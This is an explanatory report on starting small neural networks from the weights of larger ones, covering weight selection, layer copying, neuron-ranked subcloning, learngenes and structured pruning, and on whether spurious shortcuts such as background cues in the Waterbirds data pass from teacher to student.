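# Starting small neural networks from the weights of larger ones, and what happens to learned shortcuts

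## What does it mean to start a small network from a large one, and what is a shortcut?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several labels. Its output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets. The program starts from some initial values, runs the network on labelled examples, and changes every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The initial values are usually random. But if a larger network has already learned a related task, a smaller one can start from some of its weights instead, and may then train faster and end up more accurate. However, the larger network may have learned its task partly through a shortcut, such as recognising the background of a photograph instead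 of the animal in it, and copying its weights might pass that shortcut on to the smaller network.

### Weights, layers and starting values

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list that passes between them. A layer that turns 384 numbers into 384 numbers has a grid of 384 × 384 weights, or 147,456. Halving the width shrinks the grid to 192 × 192 weights, or 36,864, a quarter of the size.

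Real models shrink in the same way. *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two image classifiers from one family, ViT-S and ViT-T. Both have 12 layers, but ViT-S has width 384 and about 22 million weights, while ViT-T has width 192 and about 5 million. Other families also vary in depth. The BERT language models tested in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) range from 24 layers of width 1,024 to 2 layers of width 128.

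Training adjusts a network's existing weights step by step, so the weights need starting values. If all the weights in a layer start out equal, its units all compute the same thing, receive the same correction and stay identical. Random starting values prevent this, but their scale matters because the layers multiply one another's effects. A signal that halves at every layer shrinks about 4,000-fold after twelve layers. Standard methods therefore choose the spread of the random numbers so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. Random starting weights contain nothing learned from data. Xu and colleagues use them as their baseline, drawing most from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 and cutting off the extremes.

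The larger trained network is the teacher, and the network that receives its weights, outputs or both is the student. There are several ways to fit part of a 384 × 384 grid of weights into a 192 × 192 one, but the result is always an ordinary small network, and further training can change every copied weight. Many experiments, usually called transfer learning or fine-tuning, instead copy the whole teacher into a student of the same size. A smaller student receives only part of the teacher, so the results of those experiments are only suggestive for it.

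### Learning from the teacher's outputs

A student can also learn from a teacher without copying any of its weights, by training to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The probabilities contain more information than the label alone. Given an image of a BMW, for example, a teacher may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it assigns "carrot", and from this the student can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

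Xu and colleagues write the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

L = L_class + α · KL(p_t ‖ p_s)

Here L_class is the label loss. It is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label, so it falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The symbols p_t and p_s stand for the teacher's and the student's output probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

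KL(p_t ‖ p_s) = Σ_k p_t(k) · log( p_t(k) / p_s(k) )

The sum is over the labels k and is zero only when the teacher and student agree exactly. The number α sets how much agreement with the teacher counts relative to agreement with the labels.

For a photograph of a waterbird, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.9 to waterbird and 0.1 to landbird, while the student assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The label loss is −log 0.6, about 0.51, and the divergence is about 0.23, so with α = 1 the total loss is about 0.74. Minimising the label loss moves the student's 0.6 towards 1, while minimising the divergence moves it towards 0.9.

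Distillation also uses a setting called the temperature, T. Networks produce raw scores, and the softmax formula turns each score z into a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Scores of 8, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003 at T = 1, which are hardly more informative than the label alone. At T = 4, the same scores give 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature for both teacher and student during distillation, and multiply the teacher term by T² because its effect on the weights otherwise shrinks as T grows.

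Training a small network to match a larger network's outputs can greatly reduce its errors. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained to match a larger network, which made 67. The experiment did not involve copying any weights.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly sorts new pictures with the same placement, but its accuracy falls to chance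 when the shapes are moved elsewhere, because it learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from them which one the experimenters intended.

In this example, location is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Shape is the core feature because it predicts the label wherever the task comes up. Test pictures that keep the training correlation between location and label are in-distribution. Pictures that break it are out-of-distribution, and only these can reveal that a network has learned a shortcut.

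The standard test bed is a data set called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Label and background together make four groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the group sizes, and the 95% rule settles which size belongs to which group. Now imagine a classifier that ignores the bird and reads only the background:

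| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background reader |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

On data with these proportions, the rule is right 4,555 times out of 4,795, or 95%, so it looks like a decent bird classifier. It scores 50%, no better than chance, on a test set with each kind of bird split evenly between land and water. On the birds that contradict the rule, it scores 0%. This is its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

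The spurious gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. For image data, Cheng and colleagues use accuracy on the worst group as the out-of-distribution figure, which gives a model that classifies by background alone a gap of 95 points. Using accuracy on the balanced test set instead would give a gap of 45 points, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which figure was used.

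Real networks rarely rely on a shortcut alone. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50 network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group. It was using both the background and the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues then showed that a network can score poorly on its worst group even when it has learned the core feature. Their own ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary backgrounds, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could tell the birds apart, but the background was outweighing that information in its predictions. In this report, a shortcut is therefore defined by what a network relies on, which can be the wrong feature even when the network has also learned the right one.

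### Three routes into the student

If a student network relies on image backgrounds, it may have acquired this shortcut from the copied weights, the teacher's outputs, or its own training data.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) uses linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, to show why a response copied from the teacher can survive further training. Each training step changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If the teacher responds strongly to a pattern, and no combination of the student's training inputs contains any trace of it, training cannot change that response. The paper also plants a trigger pattern in the teacher's data and finds that networks started from that teacher remain more sensitive to the trigger than networks started from a clean one. In this experiment the teacher and student are the same size, and survival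 is easier because the new data never contain the trigger. In Waterbirds, every picture has a background, so further training can strengthen or weaken the network's reliance on it.

A student can also pick up a shortcut from the teacher's outputs, separately from any weights it inherits. Suppose the teacher sees a waterbird in a forest and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 because of the trees. The divergence term then trains the student to make the same mistake, even though the label term penalises it. Outputs can also teach the student things that are missing from its data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits they used for distillation. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias term for "3", which was too low, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the digit from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on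 pictures of other digits.

A student can learn a shortcut from its own data without any help from a teacher, as the stars and moons example shows. In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) worry that a compact student may match a well-trained teacher and still recover the easiest spurious cues from the data. They offer this as the motivation for a training method rather than as a measured result, but it is plausible, because a good teacher does not remove the cue from the data.

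The routes can also work against each other. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), teachers trained on a small clean data set reduced their students' reliance on shortcuts in the students' own data. The students did not start from their teachers' weights and had more capacity than their teachers, but the result shows that a teacher can do more than pass on shortcuts.

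### Inherited, amplified or learned afresh

A teacher and its student that fail on the same pictures invite the conclusion that one got the fault from the other. They may simply have learned from the same data. The useful distinctions all depend on what the student would have done without the teacher:

- A student learns a shortcut afresh if it would have relied on it just as much with no teacher at all.
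- It inherits the shortcut if it relies on it more than it otherwise would have, because the teacher did.
- It amplifies the shortcut if it inherits it and ends up relying on it more than the teacher does.

Papers often use "amplify" more loosely, for any student that is more biased than its teacher. Comparing the student with its teacher is not enough to distinguish the three cases, because the two usually differ in size as well.

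Attributing a student's shortcut to its teacher therefore requires a control, which is a randomly initialised student of the same size, trained on the same data with the same settings but no teacher. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) shows why. Abbasi trained networks to identify web services from encrypted traffic, adding an artificial cue to the training data that pointed to the right answer 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Reliance on the cue was measured as the drop in classification score when the cue switched from right to wrong. It was 0.103 for the teacher, which had 2.3 million weights, and 0.196 for the distilled student, which had about 100,000. A student of the same size trained without a teacher reached 0.185, so nearly all of the increase occurred without distillation. Without this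 control, distillation would have appeared to nearly double reliance on the shortcut. When the cue was always right, the distilled student relied on it less than the student trained alone did (0.870 against 0.945). The students in this study did not start from copied weights, so the results don't show what copying would have added.

An experiment that both copies weights and distils needs more than one comparison. The clean design has four students. Two start from random weights and two from copied weights, and one of each pair is trained with the teacher's outputs. I know of no way to separate the effects of copying and distillation by comparing only the student that had neither with the student that had both.

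Published controls are often not randomly initialised. Xu and colleagues use a randomly initialised network of the same size as their baseline, and even chose the training settings to suit it, but they measure accuracy, not shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues measure shortcuts in same-size students trained with and without a teacher. They describe the students without a teacher as trained from scratch, but these start from public pretrained checkpoints. Their comparison can isolate the effect of distillation, but not that of the starting weights.

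Chance is another complication, because two random starts can lead to different networks. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) recommends averaging over several starts when the student is large. A single run is often enough for compact students under strong supervision. The scores of Abbasi's two students, each averaged over three runs, differ by only 0.011, which is weak evidence either way.

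A randomly initialised control can also be too weak. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that a randomly initialised ResNet-50 was not competitive on Waterbirds, even after they retrained its last layer on balanced data. It probably learned little about birds from fewer than 5,000 training pictures. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy after the same last-layer retraining and no other training on Waterbirds. A student with copied weights could therefore beat the control on worst-group accuracy because it recognises birds better, even if it also inherited a reliance on backgrounds.

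The remedy is to add a second control, a student that starts from the weights of a teacher without the shortcut. This student and the original one both get the general benefit of copied weights, and they differ only in whether their teacher had the shortcut.

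## How are a small network's starting weights taken from a larger one?

A smaller network can't hold all of a larger one's weights, so every copying method leaves some out. Some methods drop whole layers and others shrink every layer, with or without first measuring which parts of the larger network matter most. The choice affects what the smaller network can inherit, because copying can transfer a shortcut only if it includes the weights that produce it.

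### Weight selection, step by step

Weight selection is a very simple method that can reduce both depth and width. Xu and colleagues set the small network's starting weights in three steps, without using any data.

The first step, layer selection, matches each student layer with the teacher layer that will supply its weights. In networks whose layers all have the same shape, such as ViT, a student with N layers takes the teacher's first N. ViT-S and ViT-T are equally deep, so every teacher layer has a counterpart. ConvNeXt, another image classifier, has four stages of different widths, and Xu and colleagues apply the rule within each stage. The teacher's stages have 3, 3, 9 and 3 layers and the student's have 2, 2, 6 and 2, so the last third of each teacher stage goes unused.

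The second step, component mapping, matches the parts within each layer. ViT is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer layer has an attention block, which lets each image patch or word draw on information from the others; a feed-forward block, which processes each patch or word separately; and normalisation, which rescales the numbers. Networks of one family have the same parts in every layer, so each part of the student takes its weights from its counterpart in the larger network.

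The third step, element selection, cuts each grid of weights down to size by keeping evenly spaced rows and columns. Suppose the teacher has a grid with four rows, one for each output, and six columns, one for each input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | **0.2** | −0.5 | **0.1** | 0.7 | **−0.3** | 0.4 |
| Output 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
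| Output 3 | **−0.4** | 0.9 | **0.5** | −0.6 | **0.1** | 0.2 |
| Output 4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The student needs a 2 × 3 grid. It keeps rows 1 and 3 and columns 1, 3 and 5, which leaves six of the 24 weights, with their values unchanged:

| | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Output 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The small grid produces different outputs from the large one. If the six inputs are 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, the teacher's output 1 is 0.0 and its output 3 is 1.8. The student receives only three of those inputs, with values 1, 2 and 1, and its outputs are 0.1 and 0.7. Further training has to make up for the missing inputs.

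Attention blocks divide their width into heads that work in parallel, so the choice of positions also determines whether those heads stay whole. ViT-S has six heads of width 64, and ViT-T has three. Keeping every second position takes half of each ViT-S head, and each ViT-T head then combines halves from two of them. Keeping the first 192 positions preserves three heads whole and discards the rest. The two versions ended up almost equally accurate.

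The choice of weights in weight selection doesn't depend on the data or on the weights' values, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour core features over spurious ones, or the reverse.

### Why every grid must keep the same positions

Keeping the same positions in all the grids matters much more than spacing them evenly, because of how the layers connect.

In a transformer, and in many other image networks, a layer takes a list of numbers x, computes a correction f(x), and outputs x + f(x). Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The addition is done position by position, so whatever an early layer adds at position 3 stays at position 3, and every later layer receives it through the third column of its own weights.

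In a teacher whose stream has four positions, an early layer might add 3 at position 3, and a later layer might have a weight of 2 for position 3 and −1 for position 4. Position 3 then contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the later layer's result. The student's stream has only two positions. If both layers keep positions 1 and 3, the student's second position holds the 3, the later layer multiplies it by 2, and the contribution is still 6. But if the early layer keeps positions 1 and 3 while the later layer keeps 2 and 4, the later layer multiplies the 3 by −1 and the contribution becomes −3, even though both layers have exact copies of the teacher's weights.

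Xu and colleagues tested the effect of using the same positions in every grid on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they chose positions at random but used the same ones in every grid, ViT-T reached 81.7% accuracy, about the same as with even spacing (81.4%). When they drew new positions for each grid, it reached 77.4%. Choosing positions by the size of the weights, a common pruning rule, can also select different positions in different grids, and gave 79.5%. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell less when positions differed between grids, from 83.9% to 82.8%. Even with mismatched positions, ViT-T did better than when it was randomly initialised (72.3%), so copied weights have some value without their original connections, perhaps partly because they have a suitable scale.

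The rule does not apply to the internal positions of a feed-forward block, which expands the stream into a longer list and then shrinks it again. These positions never join the stream, so each layer can keep a different set of them, as long as the rows kept in the block's first grid match the columns kept in its second. Neighbouring layers of a convolutional network, which are built from small image filters, must match in the same way. Feng, Wang and Geng (2024), in *Transferring Core Knowledge via Learngenes*, therefore require the filters they keep in one layer to match the input channels they keep in the next.

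### Keeping whole layers

The matching problem disappears if the student is as wide as the teacher. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) cut the language model BERT from 12 layers to 6 by copying every other layer in full. Halving the layers removed only 40% of the weights, from 110 million to 66 million, because the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every word or word fragment, does not shrink with the number of layers. In a biomedical model built the same way, described in *On the Effectiveness of Compact Biomedical Transformers* (2022), the table has 28,996 entries of 768 numbers each, or 22 million of the student's 65 million weights.

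After copying the weights, Sanh and colleagues trained the student on the same text that BERT had learned from, using a loss with three parts. The first measured how well the student guessed hidden words, and the second measured how closely its output probabilities matched BERT's. The third compared the internal lists of numbers in the two networks and pushed the student's to point in the same direction as BERT's, which is easy when the lists have the same length. Training took about 90 hours on eight graphics processors. A shortcut in BERT could therefore have reached DistilBERT in two ways, through the copied weights and through BERT's outputs.

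The method cannot make a network narrower, and it does not specify which layers to keep. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues found in *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) that this choice can affect performance significantly. DistilBERT takes alternate layers, while weight selection takes the first ones.

Inheritune, a method that Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, propose for language models, also begins with the first layers, but lets the student grow:

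1. Copy the teacher's embedding table, its output layer and its early layers, for example the first half, all at full width.
2. Train this student for a fixed number of steps.
3. Compare its error on held-out text with the teacher's. If it is higher, add the next few layers from the teacher and train again.

This method was also applied to GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers. The small network started with 12 layers and ended with 16, and its final version matched the full model's error.

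Sanyal and colleagues favor copying early layers because they found that in the later layers of GPT-2, the attention pattern is often almost the same for every word, so those layers hardly distinguish between words. They copied three different blocks of four layers from a 12-layer GPT-2 into separate four-layer students. After 100,000 training steps, the student that started from layers 9 to 12 did about as well as one that started from random weights, and the students that started from earlier blocks did better. All the students were as wide as their teacher and went on training on the same kind of text, so the result may not carry over to a narrower student or a different task.

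Inheritune needs no calculation before training starts, but each round is a long training run, which was 100,000 steps in these experiments. The method trains a shallower model, and copying the weights is only the first step.

### Ranking the neurons before cutting

Weight selection treats all positions alike. Weight subcloning, developed at Apple, tries to keep the ones that matter most. The procedure of Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *Weight Subcloning*, has six steps:

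1. Run the teacher on a small sample of data and record the average absolute value of each neuron's output. This is the neuron's score.
2. For the positions of the residual stream, add up the scores from all the layers to get one ranking for the whole network. Rank attention heads, and neurons inside a block, separately in each layer.
3. Reorder the rows and columns of every grid so that the highest-ranked come first.
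4. Copy the top left corner of each grid, in whatever size the student needs.
5. Multiply the copied weights by √(d/d′), where d is the teacher's width and d′ the student's.
6. Remove surplus layers from the middle of the network.

Step 3 does not change what the teacher computes, because it moves each number together with the weights that act on it. The single ranking in step 2 keeps the positions consistent, as in weight selection, and loses little because the layers largely agree on the ranking. Each layer makes only a small correction to the stream, so a position with large values in one layer usually has large values in the next. The sample can be tiny; Samragh and colleagues used 0.5% of ImageNet for image classifiers and 0.003% of the Pile, a large text collection, for GPT-2.

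The rescaling in step 5 makes up for the missing inputs. A neuron's output is a sum of d products, and if these are independent, the typical size of the sum grows with √d. Cutting the number of inputs to d′ therefore multiplies the typical size by √(d′/d), and the rescaling factor √(d/d′) reverses this. In the 4 × 6 example, the factor is √(6/3), or about 1.41, and the student's outputs change from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.14 and 0.99. Rescaling restores the typical size of the outputs but not their individual values, which were 0.0 and 1.8 in the teacher.

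Middle layers can be removed because they make the smallest corrections to the residual stream, relative to its size. Samragh and colleagues deleted single layers from trained networks and found that the error rose least when the layer came from the middle.

The score favours neurons with large outputs, but a large output is not always informative. A neuron that outputs 50 for every picture scores far higher than one that outputs 1 for birds and 0 for everything else, although only the second helps to recognise birds. The score also doesn't distinguish birds from backgrounds, so a neuron that responds strongly to water ranks high on pictures full of water, whether or not the label is about water.

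### Extracting one part and expanding it to many sizes

Developers often need the same network in several sizes. A family of methods, mostly from Southeast University in China, prepares one compact set of weights that can initialize networks of all these sizes. This set is called a learngene, by analogy with genes that pass on an ability to learn. The methods differ greatly in how they obtain it, and some don't copy the larger network's weights at all.

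Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Learngene via Stage-wise Weight Sharing for Initializing Variable-sized Models*, first train an auxiliary network with 16 layers in five stages. All the layers in a stage share one set of weights, so training adjusts only five layers' worth. The auxiliary network learns from the labels and from the outputs of LeViT-384, a large image classifier. To initialize a student network, they copy the five layers and repeat each within its own stage until the student reaches the chosen depth. They then train the student normally, and the repeated layers can become different from one another.

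The sharing trains each layer to work when applied several times in a row. When Xia, Zhu and colleagues instead repeated the layers of an ordinary five-layer network to make a 12-layer one, the 12-layer network's accuracy before further training was 27.1 points below that of a properly trained network. In their method, the student's starting weights come from the auxiliary network, and the large classifier contributes only its outputs. If the student shows one of the large classifier's shortcuts, the shortcut must have first passed through distillation or come from the training data that the networks share.

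WAVE, a later method, can vary width as well as depth. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *WAVE*, build every grid W out of small shared grids T, which they call templates:

W = Σ_t T_t ⊗ S_t

The sum is over the templates t. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which makes one scaled copy of a template for each number in S_t and arranges the copies into a larger grid. With a 192 × 192 template and a 2 × 2 S, the product is a 384 × 384 grid of four scaled copies. The templates are learned only once, over 150 passes through ImageNet, again by distillation with an auxiliary network. Each new size then requires training only the numbers in S, of which there are usually a few thousand, for a few hundred steps.

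By contrast, in *Learngene Search Across Multiple Datasets for Building Variable-Sized Models*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) copy layers directly from a 12-layer image classifier. They freeze the classifier's layers and place a trainable duplicate next to each. They then train on 12 data sets, with a small selector at each layer choosing between the frozen original and the duplicate. Originals that stay in use for more than half the data sets become the learngene. In their experiment these were layers 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which together with the embeddings contain 36 million weights. Repeating these layers gives students with 5 to 13 layers, all at full width.

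This may help with shortcuts, since a layer that helps on a dozen data sets seems less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Feng, Wang and Geng make this idea explicit. They describe a network that has learned to associate malamutes, a breed of sled dog, with snow and then mistakes a lion in the snow for a malamute, and they argue that a student should receive only core knowledge. Their method simulates evolution. In each of 250 generations, 20 networks each inherit a subset of weights and learn small classification tasks. The subsets that do best on other classes pass to the next generation, with random changes. The final subset contains about 20% of the network's weights.

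However, both methods select useful weights, and a shortcut is useful wherever its cue predicts the label. If dogs, wolves and polar bears all appear on snow in the data, a snow detector would do well in every round. The malamute illustrates this problem, which selection by accuracy alone does not solve.

### Structured pruning, then more training

Pruning began as a way to compress a finished network, but it can also supply a student's starting weights. It matters a great deal what one prunes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, cut the language model Llama-3.1-8B by half in several ways, with these results:

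| Network | Layers | Width | Feed-forward width | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0% |
| Whole layers removed | 16 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0% |
| Every layer narrowed | 32 | 3,072 | 9,216 | 0% |
| Single weights zeroed | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 50% |

The three pruned networks are each usually counted as having about 4.5 billion weights, but the count for the last one, made by unstructured pruning, leaves out the zeros. Its grids keep their original shape. In the 4 × 6 example, setting 18 weights to zero leaves a grid that still takes six inputs and gives four outputs. Unstructured pruning therefore does not produce a smaller dense network, meaning one with smaller grids and no gaps. Some chips can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four, but the zeros give little speedup on ordinary hardware.

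Packing the surviving weights into a smaller grid also works poorly. When Xu and colleagues did this with the largest weights of ViT-S, the resulting ViT-T reached 73.8% on CIFAR-100, barely more than with random initialisation. Packing separates weights from their original inputs and outputs, which breaks the connections even more than inconsistent selection does.

Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, heads or layers, leaving an ordinary small network. The main ways to choose what to remove are to learn the choice by training or to calculate it from the network's activity.

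Sheared LLaMA learns it. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, attach a mask to every part they might remove. A mask is a number z between 0 and 1, usually close to one end or the other, where 0 removes the part and 1 keeps it. Each position of the residual stream has one mask for the entire network, which again guarantees consistency, while heads and feed-forward neurons have separate masks in each layer. Training adjusts the masks and the weights together. To reach a chosen shape, it adds a penalty for each kind of part. For the heads in one layer, the penalty is

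λ · (Σz − H) + φ · (Σz − H)²

where H is the number of heads wanted. If the masks in a layer add up to 26 and the target is 20, the penalty is 6λ + 36φ. The procedure adjusts λ and φ to push the penalty up while the masks and weights adjust to bring the total loss down, and the two come to rest when the layer has the right number of heads. The highest-scoring parts then become the student.

Xia, Gao and colleagues used this method to turn LLaMA2-7B into models of 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights. Learning the masks took 0.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and each step was about five times slower than in normal training. They then trained the students on another 50 billion tokens by ordinary next-word prediction, without teacher outputs. Because the weights change while the masks are being learned, the copied weights have already had some retraining.

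Pruning removed some kinds of knowledge more than others. After further training, the pruned 1.3-billion-weight model did better on computer code than expected for a model of its size trained from scratch, but worse on general web text. Xia, Gao and colleagues therefore changed the mixture of data during training, giving the model more of whatever it was furthest behind on.

Minitron, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, calculates what to remove. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, proceed as follows:

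1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the teacher and score every head, feed-forward neuron and stream position by the size of its outputs. Add up the scores across layers.
2. Score whole layers, either by deleting each in turn and measuring how much worse the predictions get, or by how far the layer turns the stream in a new direction.
3. List the shapes that fit the desired size, usually fewer than 20, and cut the lowest-ranked parts to obtain a candidate of each shape.
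4. Train every candidate briefly, on about 1.8 billion tokens, and keep the best.
5. Train the winner to match the outputs of the uncut teacher. To go smaller still, start again from the result.

The second layer score in step 2 is 1 − cos(x, y), averaged over the samples, where x is the layer's input and y is its output. It is 0 for a layer that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged. For the scores in step 1, Muralidharan and colleagues also tried the variance of a neuron's outputs instead of their size. A neuron with a large but constant output would then score zero.

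The short trial runs in step 4 are necessary because a student's performance right after the cut doesn't reliably predict its later performance. Muralidharan and colleagues cut a 15-billion-weight model to 8 billion in different ways. Right after the cut, the student that had lost only heads and feed-forward neurons was closer to the teacher than the one whose stream had also been narrowed, with a divergence of 5.07 against 6.33. After the short training run, the student with the narrowed stream was closer, with a divergence of 0.37 against 0.42.

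The final 8-billion-weight model took 94 billion tokens to train, reportedly up to 40 times fewer than training it from scratch. The saving in computation for the whole family of models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion weights, was much smaller, a factor of 1.8, because the largest model still has to be trained.

### What the methods need and what they keep

| Method | Needed before ordinary training or distillation | Can the student be narrower? | What the student starts with |
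|---|---|---|---|
| Weight selection | Only the teacher's weights | Yes | First layers, evenly spaced positions |
| DistilBERT | Only the teacher's weights | No | Every second layer |
| Inheritune | Only the teacher's weights, but then repeated training rounds | No | Early layers, with more added later |
| Weight subcloning | One pass over a small sample | Yes | Most active positions, outer layers |
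| Stage-wise learngene | 100 to 150 passes through ImageNet, once | No | Five newly trained layers, repeated |
| WAVE | 150 passes through ImageNet, once, and a few hundred steps per size | Yes | Scaled copies of newly trained templates |
| Multi-data-set learngene | Training on 12 data sets, once | No | Layers that most data sets use, repeated |
| Sheared LLaMA | 0.4 billion tokens to learn the masks | Yes | Parts that the masks keep, already adjusted |
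| Minitron | 1,024 samples and short trial runs | Yes | Most active parts |

The first three methods select weights without using any data, which is an advantage for studying shortcuts. If students copied from a biased and an unbiased teacher differ, the difference must come from the teachers' weights. In the methods that rank or learn what to keep, the data used to make that selection also influence the student.

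This influence can be large. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Developers can shrink such a model by deleting experts that seem unimportant on a sample of text. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), removing 32 of the 128 experts in every layer shrinks one model from 30.5 to 23.3 billion weights in about half an hour, but choosing the experts on English text damages the model's Lithuanian. The way the scores work suggests a similar effect for images, though this is a prediction and not an experimental result. A ranking made on photographs in which waterbirds always appear on water would tend to keep whatever responds to water, and one made on balanced photographs might keep more of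 what responds to birds.

### Which current models began as larger ones

Of the methods described here, developers of small language models have adopted structured pruning followed by distillation. The Polish model in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) was made from the larger Bielik-11B-v3 using the Minitron recipe. The smaller of the two Korean–English models in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) is a narrowed version of the larger one. Its developers first made an intermediate model about half the original size, because they thought a student pruned directly from the teacher might depend too much on the teacher's design.

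NVIDIA uses its own method repeatedly. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a base model with 12 billion weights in 62 layers, and NVIDIA lists the 9-billion-weight models in the same release as pruned. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B*, a post on Hugging Face, NVIDIA then pruned and distilled the 9-billion-weight reasoning model to make a still smaller one. The post presents this as a way to inherit the larger model's reasoning ability. The 9-billion-weight model had already gone through alignment, the training that shapes how a model responds to users, so the smaller model could inherit its behaviour as well as its general knowledge.

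*Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, gives the most detailed account. Mistral pruned a model of 24 billion weights to 14 billion and trained the result by distillation. It then pruned the trained model to 8 billion weights and trained it again, and repeated both steps to reach 3 billion. The three models have 40, 34 and 26 layers, with widths of 5,120, 4,096 and 3,072. Mistral trained them on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, and compares this with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

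Mistral scores each layer by the size of its output relative to its input and keeps the highest-scoring layers. To narrow the stream, it uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the stream varies most, rotates the stream to line up with them and discards the other directions. Every layer uses the same rotation, for the same reason that weight selection keeps the same positions in every grid. Each position in the student is then a blend of many positions in the teacher rather than a copy of one. A cue spread over hundreds of the teacher's positions could survive intact if it accounts for much of the variation, whereas picking every second position would keep only part of it.

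The smallest Ministral gets its weights through three rounds of pruning, but its teacher for distillation during pretraining is always the original 24-billion-weight model. All three sizes contain an image encoder of 410 million weights, which Mistral copied whole from the original model and froze. If the encoder responds strongly to some spurious visual cue, further training cannot change that response and can only make the rest of the network rely on it less.

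## When do copied weights give a better small network?

Copied weights usually give a small network a head start, but the advantage left after training depends mostly on how much data the network trains on. In image classification, the final gain ranges from tens of percentage points with a few thousand training images to almost nothing with a million. Results for language models conflict. Some copying methods make training several times faster, but weight selection did no better than random initialisation.

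### Image classifiers gain most when data are scarce

Xu and colleagues tested weight selection on ten sets of images. They started ViT-T from ViT-S, and ConvNeXt-F, which has 5 million weights, from ConvNeXt-T, which has 28 million. In both pairs, the student is half as wide as its teacher. Both teachers had learned from ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million photographs. Each student trained for equally long from random and from copied weights, with the same settings. These are some of the test accuracies in percent, with the largest data set first:

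| Data set | ViT-T, random | ViT-T, copied | ConvNeXt-F, random | ConvNeXt-F, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 73.9 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Food-101 | 79.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
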